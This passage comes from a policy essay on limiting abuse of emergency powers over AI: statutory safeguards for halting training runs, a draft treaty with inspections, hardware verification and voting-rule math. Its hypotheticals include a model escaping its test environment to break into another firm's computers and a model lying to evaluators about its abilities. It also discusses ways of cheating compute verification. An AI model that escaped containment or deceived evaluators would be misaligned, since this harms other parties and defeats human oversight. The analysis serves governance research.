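Now suppose that Congress has written the statute with six safeguards:

- Defined triggers. The secretary must find a present or impending catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act defines it.
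- A written record. The order must state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. This also comes from the FRONTIER Act, and the procurement law that Hegseth used already requires a written finding.
- Independent technical findings. The FRONTIER Act makes evaluators report an imminent danger within 72 hours, but the secretary could act without them. This example adds a requirement for their findings before any final order.
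- A hearing within five days. The FRONTIER Act provides an expedited hearing at which the secretary has to justify the order, and the five days come from the Kill Switch Act's deadline for reconsidering one.
- Automatic expiry. Under the FRONTIER Act a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only on a fresh finding. American courts already set a stricter limit on their own emergency orders, which normally lapse after 14 days if the judge has not heard the other side.
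- A ban on considering the company's speech. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the summary of the FRONTIER Act includes one, so this borrows from the First Amendment and from a 1978 surveillance law, which forbids the government to treat an American as a foreign agent "solely" because of protected speech. The word "solely" is too weak here, since an official can nearly always find a second reason.

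The secretary can still stop the run on the first day, because the FRONTIER Act allows a provisional order without notice if the danger is too close to wait. The safeguards therefore don't delay an urgent halt. Under them, the secretary must state in the order that the model broke into another company's computers without human direction, and that a further escape could plausibly do more than $1 billion of damage. The secretary must also state what would end the halt, such as a repaired test environment that an evaluator has tried and failed to break.

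If the danger is real, the model will probably escape again in the evaluator's tests. The secretary then presents the result at the hearing, and the halt continues while the company works on the fault. The company loses time and money, but it can resume training where it stopped because developers save copies of a model throughout training.

If the order is a pretext, the secretary will find it harder to defend. The evaluator may report that the fault was minor and that the company has repaired it. At the hearing, the company can ask why a rival whose model escaped in the same way is still training. A demand about the police would look odd among the written conditions for lifting the order, and a private demand would be evidence that those conditions were not the real ones. The company could also point to its public refusal, and the government would then have to show that it would have ordered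 the halt anyway. Even if the secretary won every argument, the provisional order would lapse after 45 days unless the evaluator's findings supported a final one.

Forty-five days of idle chips would still cost the company $216 million, enough to make some companies give in before the hearing. A court could reduce the loss by suspending a weak order early, or the statute could use the 14-day limit instead. Congress would also have to forbid a second provisional order on the same facts. Otherwise, the secretary could renew the halt, as Indian officials renewed their short internet shutdowns.

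The precise statute also has a safety drawback. Suppose the model had not escaped, but its developers had noticed it giving evaluators false answers about its abilities. Many researchers would want the run stopped until somebody understood why. The vague statute would have allowed that halt, but the precise one might not, because the secretary might be unable to show that 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were imminent. Congress could allow a much shorter halt on weaker evidence, perhaps a week for an evaluator to examine the model. A week is long enough to learn something, and a halt that costs about $34 million, as it would in this example, is less useful for extortion than a longer one.

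No version of the statute would help a company that officials pressure informally, because its safeguards would apply only to formal orders. Leicht observes that developers already do what officials ask because they fear something worse, and a secretary who phones a chief executive does not have to make a written finding. A law could require officials to record every request to delay a model and report it to Congress, as the FRONTIER Act would require for formal orders. Officials could ignore that law too, but the company would then have a violation to complain about, which it lacks now.

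## Proposed international AI agreements with inspections and enforcement

When a government halts a training run at home, runs abroad can continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States stopped frontier development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit known for arguing that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction.

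A draft treaty of fifteen articles, published in November 2025, would stop progress towards superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades. Its drafters concede that the political will for it does not exist. The draft is still useful because it puts inspections and the use of force into treaty language, so anyone can check the wording for ways to abuse it.

### Limits, registers and inspections

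The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and some models released by 2025 had already exceeded it. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer must show its code and data to a new Coalition Technical Body, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission.

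Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every large cluster into declared buildings and give the Technical Body a register of them, and it would have to update the register at least every 90 days. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so hobbyists are unlikely to break the ban by accident, though a company with 1,600 of them could break it in about a week.

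Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing models. Inspectors would monitor the buildings that house the chips with cameras and power meters, and could rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results match. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

The draft also bans research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes about eighty times as many. The ban extends to teaching and publishing, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This would give governments a lawful reason to monitor thousands of scientists. *Verifying Restrictions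 on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people could use verification methods for harmful purposes.

An agreement signed now would probably need more intrusive checks than the draft contains. Scher and colleagues assumed that people could safely keep running the models of mid-2025. They wrote that once models can do much of AI research, inspectors would also have to check what people use the models for. By late 2026 frontier models were already doing part of that research.

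Anyone who reports a violation in good faith would get protection from retaliation, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A member that suspects a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Within 24 hours of the order, the host would have to open the site to inspectors whom both it and the accuser accept. No country would have to allow more than 20 such inspections a year.

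### Who decides

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and its first members would be the United States and China. Under the draft, "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members", and each member could veto the Technical Body's actions. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could change the training limits alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore these suggestions, and its own amendments would take effect without anyone else's consent.

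Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement is realistic because the two countries lead in AI, neither would join a treaty that the other could control, and a small council can act quickly. The mutual veto also protects each country from the other. For example, China could not use a false claim to force an inspection of an American data centre.

A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus and, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft does not make an accused member abstain. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, whether the accusation was true or false. India or France could do so only if it had joined the Council. The United States and China would have to rely on routine monitoring, whistleblowers and their own spies to check on each other.

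### How members could abuse the inspections

In Iraq, American agencies spied through rigged UN monitoring equipment. AI inspections would give inspectors access to model weights, which are more valuable to a competitor because anyone who copies them can run the model. The draft agreement forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of the building. But the Technical Body may ask for copies of a model during and after training, and Article X requires it to give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates".

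Under Article XIII, countries will not gain access to models they did not train. The draft does not settle whether this article or the sharing rule in Article X prevails. If Article X does, a French developer that submits to inspection would in effect be giving its model to American and Chinese intelligence. The drafters could exempt weights, code and training data from the sharing rule, but the United States and China want raw information because they don't trust anyone else's summary.

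False accusations are a danger mainly for countries outside the Council. An inspection requires "credible information", which the draft does not define. A hostile intelligence service could forge a document or pay a supposed whistleblower, and the accused country might never see the evidence. The limit of 20 inspections a year makes harassment harder, but the draft sets no penalty for an abusive request, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention can make the accuser pay. A penalty would have to require proof of bad faith, or it would also deter honest accusers whose evidence is incomplete.

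Selective enforcement would be easier still. The head of the Technical Body can exempt activities considered safe, such as medical technology, even from the outright ban. Either the American or the Chinese inspector "may withhold approval or require modifications" for any training run in the monitored range, without giving reasons. An inspector could therefore approve an American hospital's model and delay a similar one from a Canadian rival. If inspectors had to publish their reasons, outsiders could at least compare the two decisions.

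The treaty could also freeze a rival's position. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Their owners could keep running them, while a country that had not yet trained one could never catch up. The Council may cap the world's production of AI chips, and its members must unanimously approve any transfer of chipmaking machines, even to another member. The United States could therefore keep restricting sales of those machines to China by withholding its consent.

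A low limit is not by itself evidence of a pretext, because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the model becomes dangerous. The United States would also lose its lead under the limit, as Scher and colleagues admit. Whether the restrictions end when they are no longer needed would be better evidence. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have years of success in making AI systems safe, among other conditions, but the treaty's articles include no such test and no end date. A review conference would meet every three years but could not change the rules. Two governments that had come to like their position could therefore keep the restrictions after the reason for them had gone.

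Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give one to ten people unrivalled power. Readers who share that forecast have a good reason to accept some risk of abuse, but not the particular gaps described above, since the drafters could close most of them without allowing any extra training runs.

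### Force against violators

Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" against a country or group that is building superintelligence, or is about to, whether or not it has joined the treaty. These include hacking, chip seizures and military attacks on data centres. The evidence must be credible, and the action must be necessary and proportionate. Members should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies.

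The draft requires that Protective Actions "are not used as a pretext for territorial acquisition, regime change, resource extraction" or wider military aims, and it prohibits annexation and permanent occupation. The attacker must also publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Resolution 1973 had no such requirement. If NATO had been required to state in March 2011 what would end the bombing of Libya, its change of aim would have been much harder to deny.

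The weakness is again in who decides, because each state judges for itself whether the evidence is credible and force is necessary. The Council reviews the attack only afterwards, and because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself. The other members will have promised not to retaliate against "measured" actions. In practice, the article would constrain them while letting the two strongest members judge their own conduct.

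Article II makes it easier to justify an attack. If a developer exceeds the training limits without permission, the treaty presumes that the developer is trying to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The presumption has a sensible purpose, because nobody can prove what a developer intends and waiting for proof might be fatal. But it would also apply to a company that trained an unapproved medical model slightly over the limit. An attack on that company would still have to be proportionate, but the attacker would not need evidence that the company was trying to build superintelligence. A fairer rule would let the accused rebut the presumption by admitting inspectors within a day or two.

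Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents, but both are awkward examples. Few of the targets in Iraq were connected to banned weapons, and after the strikes on Iran, inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium. Bombing a data centre could similarly destroy some chips and end the inspections that would show whether there were others.

The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft stretches the UN Charter's right of self-defence to cover pre-emptive action, on the grounds that superintelligence could threaten everyone and arrive quickly. A treaty cannot take away the Charter's protection from countries that never signed it. Leaving the treaty would not help a country that had signed. The country would have to give a year's notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still be a possible target.

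The best defence of these proposals is that governments that truly believed a rival was about to cause human extinction would use force whatever the law said. If so, written limits on force are better than none.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the leading AI powers already face the threat of sabotage by their rivals, even without a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. A state with sole control of vastly superior AI could dominate the others, so its rivals have a strong reason to stop it from gaining that control. They can do so fairly easily, by hacking the project or, at worst, bombing its data centres. A government that expects this has much less to gain from racing ahead.

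*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes ways a state could sabotage a rival's AI project, from cyberattacks and "model poisoning" (corrupting a model) to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It adds that one motive might be fear that the rival will lose control of its AI. The threat of sabotage alone could make governments restrain their own developers.

The argument for deterrence is serious as long as no treaty exists. Deterrence doesn't require an international inspection body, and it could restrain the United States and China, which no court or council can easily coerce.

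But the comparison with nuclear weapons has an important weakness. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a saboteur acts in advance, based on an estimate of what a rival's unfinished software will be able to do. Each state decides for itself what counts as a bid for dominance, and one that has fallen behind commercially has a motive to see such a bid in any new model. Secrecy makes abuse easier still, because states can avoid justifying sabotage they never admit to. The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but neither government officially admitted it.

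A threat also deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Without an agreed limit, a developer cannot tell which training run would provoke an attack. A state that stays below the limit also needs a way to prove it, which Iraq lacked in 2003. Sabotage therefore works much better as a deterrent with public thresholds and some form of inspection, even though it was meant to make these parts of a treaty unnecessary.

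### What an inspector would learn

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors might be able to check a model without seeing it. The inspected country declares its models, data and code in confidence. A test program then examines them on computers that both sides have secured. The inspectors supply and guard the chips, while the inspected country controls the room, the cables and everything that leaves. The program might repeat random segments of a training run to see whether they produce the declared model. The weights would never leave the room, and the inspectors could learn as little as "pass" or "fail".

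An inspector who learns only that a model failed a test cannot say why, which makes honest mistakes hard to correct. Human auditors could investigate further if they saw intermediate results, but they would then learn more of the host's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this work, because the host could wipe their memory afterwards. Showing the host the test in advance may also help it cheat, but otherwise the host has to trust that the test is fair.

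Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent methods of verification.

| Method | What inspectors would learn | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which declared code and data the chips used, or only whether they complied | Existing features are probably hackable, and a fix may require new chips |
| Devices that tap the data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
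| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the chips did much more work than the owner declared | Technical problems remain unsolved, and small violations could go unnoticed |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Governments could start soon, but results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Whether accounts conflict | Governments could start soon, but people can lie |
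| National intelligence | Whatever each government can find out | It already exists, but other countries cannot easily check its findings |

The methods that protect secrets best are the least ready. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the security technology these methods use. If four million H100s turned out to have flawed security, replacing them would cost about $120 billion. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the version on AI chips did not yet work across several chips, while a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands.

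Researchers are also trying to avoid relying on hardware that both sides must trust, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). That paper addresses whether chips did the declared work, but not whether the work was allowed.

An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore depend heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. These can be effective because a secret project on the scale of today's frontier models would need many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. But the number of people needed may fall as AI takes over more of the work, and methods that rely on people are the easiest to turn into ordinary espionage. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse the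 technology.

The technical methods could also be abused, because a device that monitors a data centre could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues want both sides to use devices with the same simple design, keep them off the internet, and take apart a random sample. Such a check might have exposed the rigged equipment in Iraq.

Their methods cover only computing on the scale of thousands of chips running for months. This spares small companies and private users, but the technical checks might miss someone who runs a stolen frontier model on a few machines.

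### Governance built into chips

Chips could also enforce an agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a secure processor to each data-centre AI chip. It could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used and, if governments wanted, block forbidden work. This goes much further than the location checks proposed in the US Congress, and Aarne and Petrie accept that governments could abuse it.

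The simplest proposed safeguard is to let the processor report on the chip's work but give it no power to stop that work, so no foreign official could switch the chips off. The owner would always know what the processor was being used to prove and could decline, although refusing might make other governments suspicious. The drawback is that the new owner of a smuggled chip could use it for anything.

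Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement without enforcement could be more stable than one with it, because a state that caught another cheating could respond at once, using its own unrestricted chips. They support this with a simple model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the first to cheat has a 75% chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.75, or 1.125, before allowing for catastrophe. A state should therefore keep the agreement if it thinks a race has more than about an 11% chance of ending in catastrophe.

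The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If winning is worth 2, the risk has to exceed a third. If instead quick detection cuts the cheater's chance of winning to 60%, cheating is worth only 0.9, and the agreement holds even between governments that see no danger in AI. The model leaves out a lot, including leaders who misjudge their chances, but it illustrates why fast and reliable verification matters so much.

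If governments do want chips that block forbidden work, Aarne and Petrie propose requiring every approving state, probably a few major powers or blocs, to sign each change to the rules. Chips would reject an update that lacked a signature, so the United States could not add a rule aimed at China, and China could not add one aimed at political speech. Aarne and Petrie admit that changes would be slow and that the state most willing to take risks would in effect set the rules, since it could refuse anything stricter. These drawbacks would be serious if a new danger appeared within months.

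The rules would also expire, for example after about three months, so that owners had to install the current version. Unlike a sunset clause in a law, which restores people's freedom when an emergency power lapses, this expiry would lock the chip. An approving state could therefore threaten to shut down the whole industry by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. Those approvers could then cheat by publicly agreeing to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for their own data centres. Chips that report which version they are running would make this harder, though a government could claim that some of its chips had gone missing.

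A guaranteed minimum of permitted computing would reduce the harm from a deadlock. Small clusters could run anything, and work that the authorities had once approved, such as running a model known to be safe, would stay legal permanently. Aarne and Petrie compare this guarantee to a bill of rights. It would stop governments from using the chips to censor small models, but they expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions.

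Some designs would require each chip to have a licence that officials renew. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough, so a chip would stop working only if all of them refused. Scher and colleagues mention the opposite design as an option for their treaty, with locks that need approval from several parties, which would let a single government switch off another's chips. Aarne and Petrie's rule would largely answer China's fear of an American kill switch, because China could license its own chips. For the same reason, it could not stop China or the United States from breaking the agreement. It would work mainly against smugglers and states that no major power was willing to protect, and the major powers could still agree to cut off a smaller country.

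None of these safeguards helps if someone has tampered with the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each device with two processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, a factory that slipped in 1,000 altered devices would have a 63% chance of being caught at that stage. A factory that slipped in 100 would have only about a 10% chance of being caught, and that many devices could be enough to steal a model but not to train one.

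The worst failure would be for one state to secretly learn how to bypass the rules built into its own processors. It could then refuse to sign any relaxation of those rules, leaving its rivals bound by limits it no longer obeyed. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even the possibility of this might make such chips unacceptable to major powers. Chips that only verify compliance would not create this danger, which is a good reason to begin with them.

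## How the cases compare, and which safeguards limit abuse

The safeguards proposed for AI treaties and chips are still untried, so the best evidence about them comes from past cases in which governments cited security or the protection of civilians to justify intervening.

| Case | Stated reason | Evidence of another purpose | Who could review it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2011 | Protecting civilians | Allies kept bombing after saving Benghazi and did not pursue a ceasefire | The Security Council, where three of the attackers had vetoes | The rebels overthrew Gaddafi |
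| Ukraine, 2022 | Stopping genocide in Donbas | Russia attacked Kyiv and annexed land outside Donbas | The International Court of Justice, but not the invasion itself | Russia ignored an order to stop |
| UN inspections in Iraq, 1990s | Disarmament | American agencies spied through UN equipment | The UN, after press reports | The UN replaced the inspectorate |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Hidden weapons | Governments did not wait for the inspectors to finish | Inspectors, who could test the claim but not stop the war | Searchers found no stockpiles |
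| Strikes on Iran, 2025 and 2026 | A nuclear threat | In 2026 Trump also called for a new government | Nuclear inspectors, until Iran shut them out | Inspectors lost track of the uranium |
| Iran's shutdown, January 2026 | Security against terrorists | It hid the killing of protesters | Nobody independent | Security forces killed thousands |
| Kashmir's shutdown, 2019–2021 | Preventing militant violence | It began as India revoked the region's autonomy | India's Supreme Court | The court set rules but left the shutdown in place |
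| American steel tariffs, 2018 | Keeping steel mills open | Trump used them to bargain with Canada | WTO panels | The United States lost and kept the tariffs |
| American emergency tariffs, 2025 | Drugs and trade deficits | The government expected $4 trillion | The Supreme Court, which reviewed only the power | The government switched to another law |
| AI chip controls, since 2022 | Chinese military use | From 2025 the government sold permission to export | Hardly anyone | Controls continue, with licensed sales |
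| Anthropic's designation, 2026 | Risk of sabotage | Hegseth used it as a threat in contract talks | Two federal courts | The courts disagreed |

### False claims, drift and open disputes

Russia's claim of genocide was false when Putin made it, and the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could switch off Claude during a war was contradicted by how the software worked. An independent check of the facts would have shown within weeks that either claim was false.

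The same check would have helped little in Libya, where the danger was serious when the Security Council voted and the abuse came later. The search for Iraq's weapons and the chip controls also began with a real danger. When the danger is real at the start, a government needs a set end point, such as an expiry date or a published statement of what would end the intervention.

Nobody outside Iran's government can say how far it had rebuilt its nuclear programme by February 2026, though inspections could settle much of that question. In Anthropic's case, most of the facts are public, but the judges disagree about what the law means, so more evidence would not help much. Congress could, however, rewrite the statute.

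### States of emergency and democratic decline

A handful of well-documented cases cannot show how often governments misuse exceptional powers, but research on states of emergency covers many more cases. A state of emergency is a formal declaration that gives the executive extra powers during a crisis. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. That share excludes abuse that a constitution permits, such as renewing an emergency long after the danger has passed.

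The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency (*Autocratization by Decree*, 2020). An earlier version of their paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%.

Lührmann and Rooney described the method of the earlier version in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They took their measure of democracy from V-Dem, a research institute that collects ratings from more than 3,000 country experts. They matched the 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown in these ratings with records of declared emergencies, and allowed for other influences, including economic development and inequality.

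The 75% is a relative increase. If 4 in 100 democracies would have declined without an emergency (a number invented for illustration), 7 in 100 would decline with one, and the other 93 would not.

It also does not prove that emergencies cause the decline. An insurgency can both damage a democracy and lead to an emergency. A leader who already plans to dismantle the courts may declare an emergency because it is a convenient way to do so, and might find another way if the law did not allow emergencies. The experts may also have given a country a lower score partly because it had declared an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of an illness but may also make it worse.

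Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, found that in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, emergencies declared over domestic man-made events were associated with democratic decline, but those declared over natural disasters were not. Extra powers alone therefore do not seem to cause the decline. One possible explanation for the difference is that a president can blame opponents for a riot but not for an earthquake. Another is that the decline comes from the conflict that led to the emergency.

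Case studies show how states of emergency can damage democracy. Hungary has had one emergency after another since 2015, over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*. These emergencies often gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis. Turkey faced a real threat in 2016, when soldiers tried to overthrow the government, but Lührmann and Rooney report that the government used the emergency to fire more than 140,000 people and close independent media. The institute chose five countries where democracy had already declined, so its study cannot show how often emergencies cause such damage.

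### Necessity and narrow definitions

The *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (UN Economic and Social Council, 1985) are the best-known standard for judging emergency measures. They came out of a 1984 meeting of legal experts in Siracusa, Sicily, and interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that lets states restrict some rights for reasons such as national security and suspend some in an emergency. Under the principles, the state must show that a restriction meets a pressing need, is proportionate to its aim and is no harsher than the aim requires.

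The test for suspending rights is stricter. The danger must threaten the life of the nation, and economic difficulties alone do not count. Officials must assess each measure separately, and its severity, duration and geographic reach must not exceed what is strictly necessary. The government may not use exceptional powers if ordinary ones would be enough. The judgement of the national authorities "cannot be accepted as conclusive", which rules out a self-judging clause.

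By these standards, cutting off Kashmir for a year and a half would be hard to justify even if every warning about militants was true. However, the principles are not binding, and because they protect people's rights against their own governments, they have little bearing on invasions or tariffs.

One of them would also be dangerous if lawmakers copied it into AI law. The principles forbid suspending rights "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". That rule is sensible for detention without trial, but it would rule out even a brief halt to a training run when a model has deceived its evaluators but has not yet harmed anyone.

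Narrow wording worked as a safeguard against the emergency tariffs, because the Supreme Court could decide that a power to "regulate" imports did not include taxing them. It failed in Anthropic's second case, where two judges read "otherwise manipulate" broadly enough to cover a supplier that openly limits its product. A definition protects people best when it is based on a result that outsiders can verify, such as a number of deaths, and has no catch-all words like "otherwise".

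### Written records and publicity

A requirement to record evidence before acting makes it harder to invent reasons later. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon wrote its risk assessment after Hegseth had announced the result, which helped persuade Judge Lin that the reasons were pretexts. Records do less to prevent abuse when nobody can act on them. In March 2003 the Security Council had the inspectors' finding that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets, but the invasion went ahead.

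Officials may also tamper with the record. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, which the law required him to discuss with his Cabinet first. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that the courts found Yoon had denied Cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsified the official proclamation to hide this and later destroyed the document. He is serving seven years for these offences and for using his guards to resist arrest. Because the law required a Cabinet discussion, there were witnesses, and several people at the meeting testified that Yoon had simply informed them of his decision.

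Publishing the record lets people outside the government use it. Indians have been able to challenge network shutdowns in court partly because the Supreme Court required officials to publish the shutdown orders, though many states did not comply. The American chip licences became public only after the government had approved the sales, too late to affect them.

Some evidence has to stay secret for a time because publishing it would expose an informant or help an attacker. For emergencies after terrorist attacks, the law professor Bruce Ackerman has proposed giving opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees. The government would have to show these committees every document immediately, and the committees would decide how much to release. Opposition politicians have little reason to hide a government's embarrassments, but they would not want voters to blame them for helping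 terrorists. A similar committee could have asked in July 2025 what had changed about the H20 chip since April.

### Independent review

Reviewers need independence, access to the evidence and the power to stop a measure. India's shutdown committees lack independence because they consist of officials from the government that issued the order. The International Court of Justice was independent but had no jurisdiction over Russia's invasion. The WTO panels on steel were independent and had jurisdiction, but the United States made their ruling ineffective by appealing to a court that had no judges. Lin, who issued the March injunction against the Anthropic measures, came closest to having all three, but the injunction could not cover the exclusion under the second statute.

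Peltz found that abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and in countries where opposition parties could investigate the government. The finding on high courts supports giving courts a role, although countries with strong courts tend to have other strengths that may also reduce abuse.

Judges with full powers may still hesitate to use them. French police operated under a state of emergency for two years after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Johnson notes in *Permanent Emergency* that the Conseil d'Etat called for the strictest level of scrutiny, but that an analysis of the decisions found courts often applied a lower one. This caution protects the public when the threat is real, and a court hearing within days, as in the training-run example, limits the harm when it is not.

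### Expiry and rising majorities

An expiry date is the most direct safeguard against a mission growing beyond its mandate. France's 1994 mission to Rwanda was authorized for two months, and its troops left on time. The mandate for Libya had no end date, and the allies kept fighting until Gaddafi was killed.

An expiry date is a weak safeguard if the government can extend its own powers, as American presidents do every year. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records another renewal in November 2025 of the emergency over the 1979 hostage crisis. Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948. Its parliament has to vote on each extension, but Johnson argues that renewal has become routine. France let its emergency expire in 2017 but first wrote several of the powers into ordinary law, including the power to restrict people's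 movement without a warrant.

In 2004, Ackerman proposed raising the vote needed to extend an emergency as it goes on. The government could act alone for one week, or up to two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then keep the emergency going for two or three months. After that, 60% of legislators would have to approve the next two months, 70% the two after that, and 80% every later extension. The opposition would soon be able to block an extension, so the government would have to convince it that the danger was still real.

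In the United States, the president's veto lets an emergency continue with the support of just over a third of either house. Under Ackerman's rule, the president would need the support of four-fifths of the legislators to continue it after about seven months.

The high threshold is also the plan's main weakness, because a fifth of the legislature plus one member could end a justified emergency, perhaps in exchange for something unrelated. Ackerman designed the scheme for occasional terrorist attacks with long calm periods between them. It would work well for a halt to one company's training run, which should end once engineers have fixed the fault, but badly for chip controls, since China's military will still want the chips in year ten. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), a critical reply, raises the separate concern that ordinary constitutional law would openly give way whenever Congress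 authorised an emergency.

### Shared authorisation: a worked example

A government could also be required to persuade several independent bodies before it acts. The benefit depends on how many have to agree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four approvers vote on proposals to shut down data centres that might be training a dangerous model. Each approver accepts a justified shutdown with probability 0.9 and an abusive one with probability 0.2, and none influences the others.

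| Rule | Justified measures that pass | Abusive measures that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One approver decides alone | 90% | 20% |
| Three of four must agree | about 95% | about 2.7% |
| All four must agree | about 66% | about 0.16% |

The 0.948 in the middle row is the chance that all four accept a justified measure (0.9⁴ = 0.656) plus the chance that exactly three do (4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.292).

Requiring three of four approvers blocks fewer justified measures and stops more abusive ones than relying on a single approver, because one mistake no longer decides the outcome. Requiring all four blocks another 29 of every 100 justified measures and stops another 2.6 of every 100 abusive ones. If governments proposed equal numbers of each, unanimity would make sense only if an abusive measure did more than eleven times as much harm as the loss of a justified one. An abusive invasion may do that much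 harm, but an abusive inspection is unlikely to.

These gains disappear if the approvers are allies who vote together. If all four follow the same leader, any rule gives the results of a single approver, 90% and 20%. The same happens under the three-of-four rule if only three are allies, because they can always outvote the fourth. The result is even worse if two approvers always support the requesting government, which then needs only one of the other two, and 36% of its abusive measures pass.

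Aarne and Petrie consider this danger for rules built into AI chips. If a large majority of states could change the rules, a coalition might slow down a type of chip that one rival mainly uses, perhaps to make that rival share its technology. Major powers would therefore probably demand a veto, which would push the system towards unanimity, where many justified measures are blocked. Smaller states could share a single seat among the approvers, which would give them a say without adding many vetoes.

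Politically independent approvers can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same intelligence. In 2003 the French and German services also suspected that Iraq had chemical weapons, although their governments opposed the war. Approvers therefore need their own inspectors or evaluators as well as their own votes.

Delay also reduces the share of justified measures that pass. Suppose each approver has only an 80% chance of answering in time. The chance that an approver says yes to a justified measure in time falls from 90% to 72%, so a rule requiring three of four approvals passes only 69% of justified measures, and a rule requiring all four passes 27%. In Rwanda, most of the deaths happened within a few weeks, so a slow approval would have been almost as bad as a refusal.

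One way around this is to let the government act alone at first and require the votes within days. This works for pausing a training run, which can resume from a saved copy, but not for bombing a data centre. Another is to let a measure proceed unless enough approvers object, as with challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the original example, without delays, letting measures proceed unless three of four approvers object would allow 99.6% of justified measures and 18% of abusive ones. An 18% chance of allowing an abusive measure is reasonable for a prompt inspection with managed access but far too high for an attack.

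Requiring more approvals does not guarantee that governments will behave better. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergency declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This may simply be because the requirement gives governments one more rule to break. If so, the requirement may not have prevented the abuse, but it made the abuse easier to identify.

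### Penalties for false claims

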